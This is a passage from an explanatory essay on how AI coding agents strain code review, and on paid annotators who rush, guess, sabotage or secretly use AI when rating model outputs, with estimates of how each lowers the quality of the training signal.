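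(14 − 10) − (11 − 10) = 3 hours

The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups, such as a general trend towards longer reviews. The result is the effect of the agent only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because when a firm adopts an agent depends heavily on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. This is reasonable, but it could fail if firms tend to buy agents just as they start large new projects, which would lengthen reviews anyway.

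After firms adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. Reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. The number of planned tasks that firms completed did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton conclude that code review had become a bottleneck.

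The extra revisions and comments suggest that reviewers were still finding things to object to. They might have been finding more bugs or asking for tidier code. Wang and colleagues point out that agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified are consistently longer than the human reference patches, so reviewers may also have more to read.

Reviewers under this kind of pressure would plausibly give worse feedback, though Chen and Stratton did not measure this. With less time for each line, they may approve more changes because the code looks right, as Monperrus argues they already do. The engineer from the earlier example approves 90% of correct programs and 25% of wrong ones. If being rushed raises the second figure to 40%, and 40 programs in 100 are correct, the chance that an approved program is correct falls from 71% to 60%. A company that trains on those approvals would be rewarding more bugs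 without any visible change in its data.

On the other hand, longer reviews with more comments suggest that most reviewers were still reading the code, and more comments could mean better training data. The average could include both reviewers who read closely and reviewers who had stopped reading. Settling the question would require tracking how many approved changes later turned out to be wrong, before and after adoption.

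The closest evidence comes from Faros AI, another company that sells engineering analytics. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that in Faros AI's data on 22,000 developers, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than individual productivity. Developers who write more code will produce more bugs even if its quality stays the same, but that can't explain the rise in incidents per pull request. This rise suggests that reviewers are letting more faults through. However, the figures come from a vendor and, unlike Chen and Stratton's estimates, don't separate the effect of AI from other changes at the same firms.

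### The people paid to give feedback

Paid annotators don't have to ship a product by a deadline, but they have other reasons to rush. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media, that contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's answers have lost their jobs for using AI to do it. Cox spoke to three contractors on various OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. According to one document, projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors.

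All three said that the rules forbid reviewers from using AI, and two said that people had lost work over it. One admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another said that colleagues used AI "all the time".

The rules also forbid reviewers of contractors' work from using AI-detection software, which one document calls unreliable. Reviewers instead look for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work, and they must not tell contractors what made them suspicious.

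Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which supplies experts to AI companies. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

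A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

These accounts are good evidence that such things happen, particularly since the rules and Mercor's reply both treat AI use as a real problem. But they can't show how common this is, because four anonymous people who chose to talk to a reporter are not a representative sample of more than ten thousand, and people with a grievance may be more likely to come forward. Cox also describes people rating ChatGPT's answers in general, and engineers who review code may behave differently.

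The fourth contractor may be right that a few careless people do little harm. Suppose careful raters pick the better of two programs 85% of the time. If one rater in ten chooses at random, overall accuracy falls to 81.5%. An equally skilled rater who deliberately picks the worse program does twice as much damage, so one such rater in twenty has the same effect. Random mistakes like these mostly slow training down, as the theory of noisy rewards predicts.

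Secret use of AI by contractors could do more harm, even though models caught more inserted bugs than they did in OpenAI's CriticGPT experiments. Contractors who consult the same chatbot will tend to share its mistakes. If the chatbot also tends to overlook the same errors as the model in training, the company will lose the main benefit of paying people, which is that they might notice what the model misses.

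Pay varies a lot. Mercor says the AI training jobs it fills pay an average of $105 an hour, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, while a generalist job checking AI search results pays $50. Workers must sign non-disclosure agreements, and job advertisements usually don't name the AI company. This secrecy is partly why most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous accounts.

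The advertised rate can also be misleading. The essay *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by circe, describes a friend who wrote mathematics problems for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI. Writing problems paid $50 an hour, but about half of his assigned tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25. He did two hours of unpaid training and earned nothing for a problem if the model solved it too quickly. Outlier eventually deactivated his account without saying what he had done wrong.

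This is one person's experience, told by a friend, and it concerns mathematics. But if companies pay for code review in the same way, they give people a reason to hurry through the checking, which matters most for catching bugs. A company could measure the damage by mixing programs it knows to be wrong into each contractor's work and counting how many the contractor approves. That would also catch people who choose at random and show whether those who secretly use AI are making the data worse or only breaking the rules.
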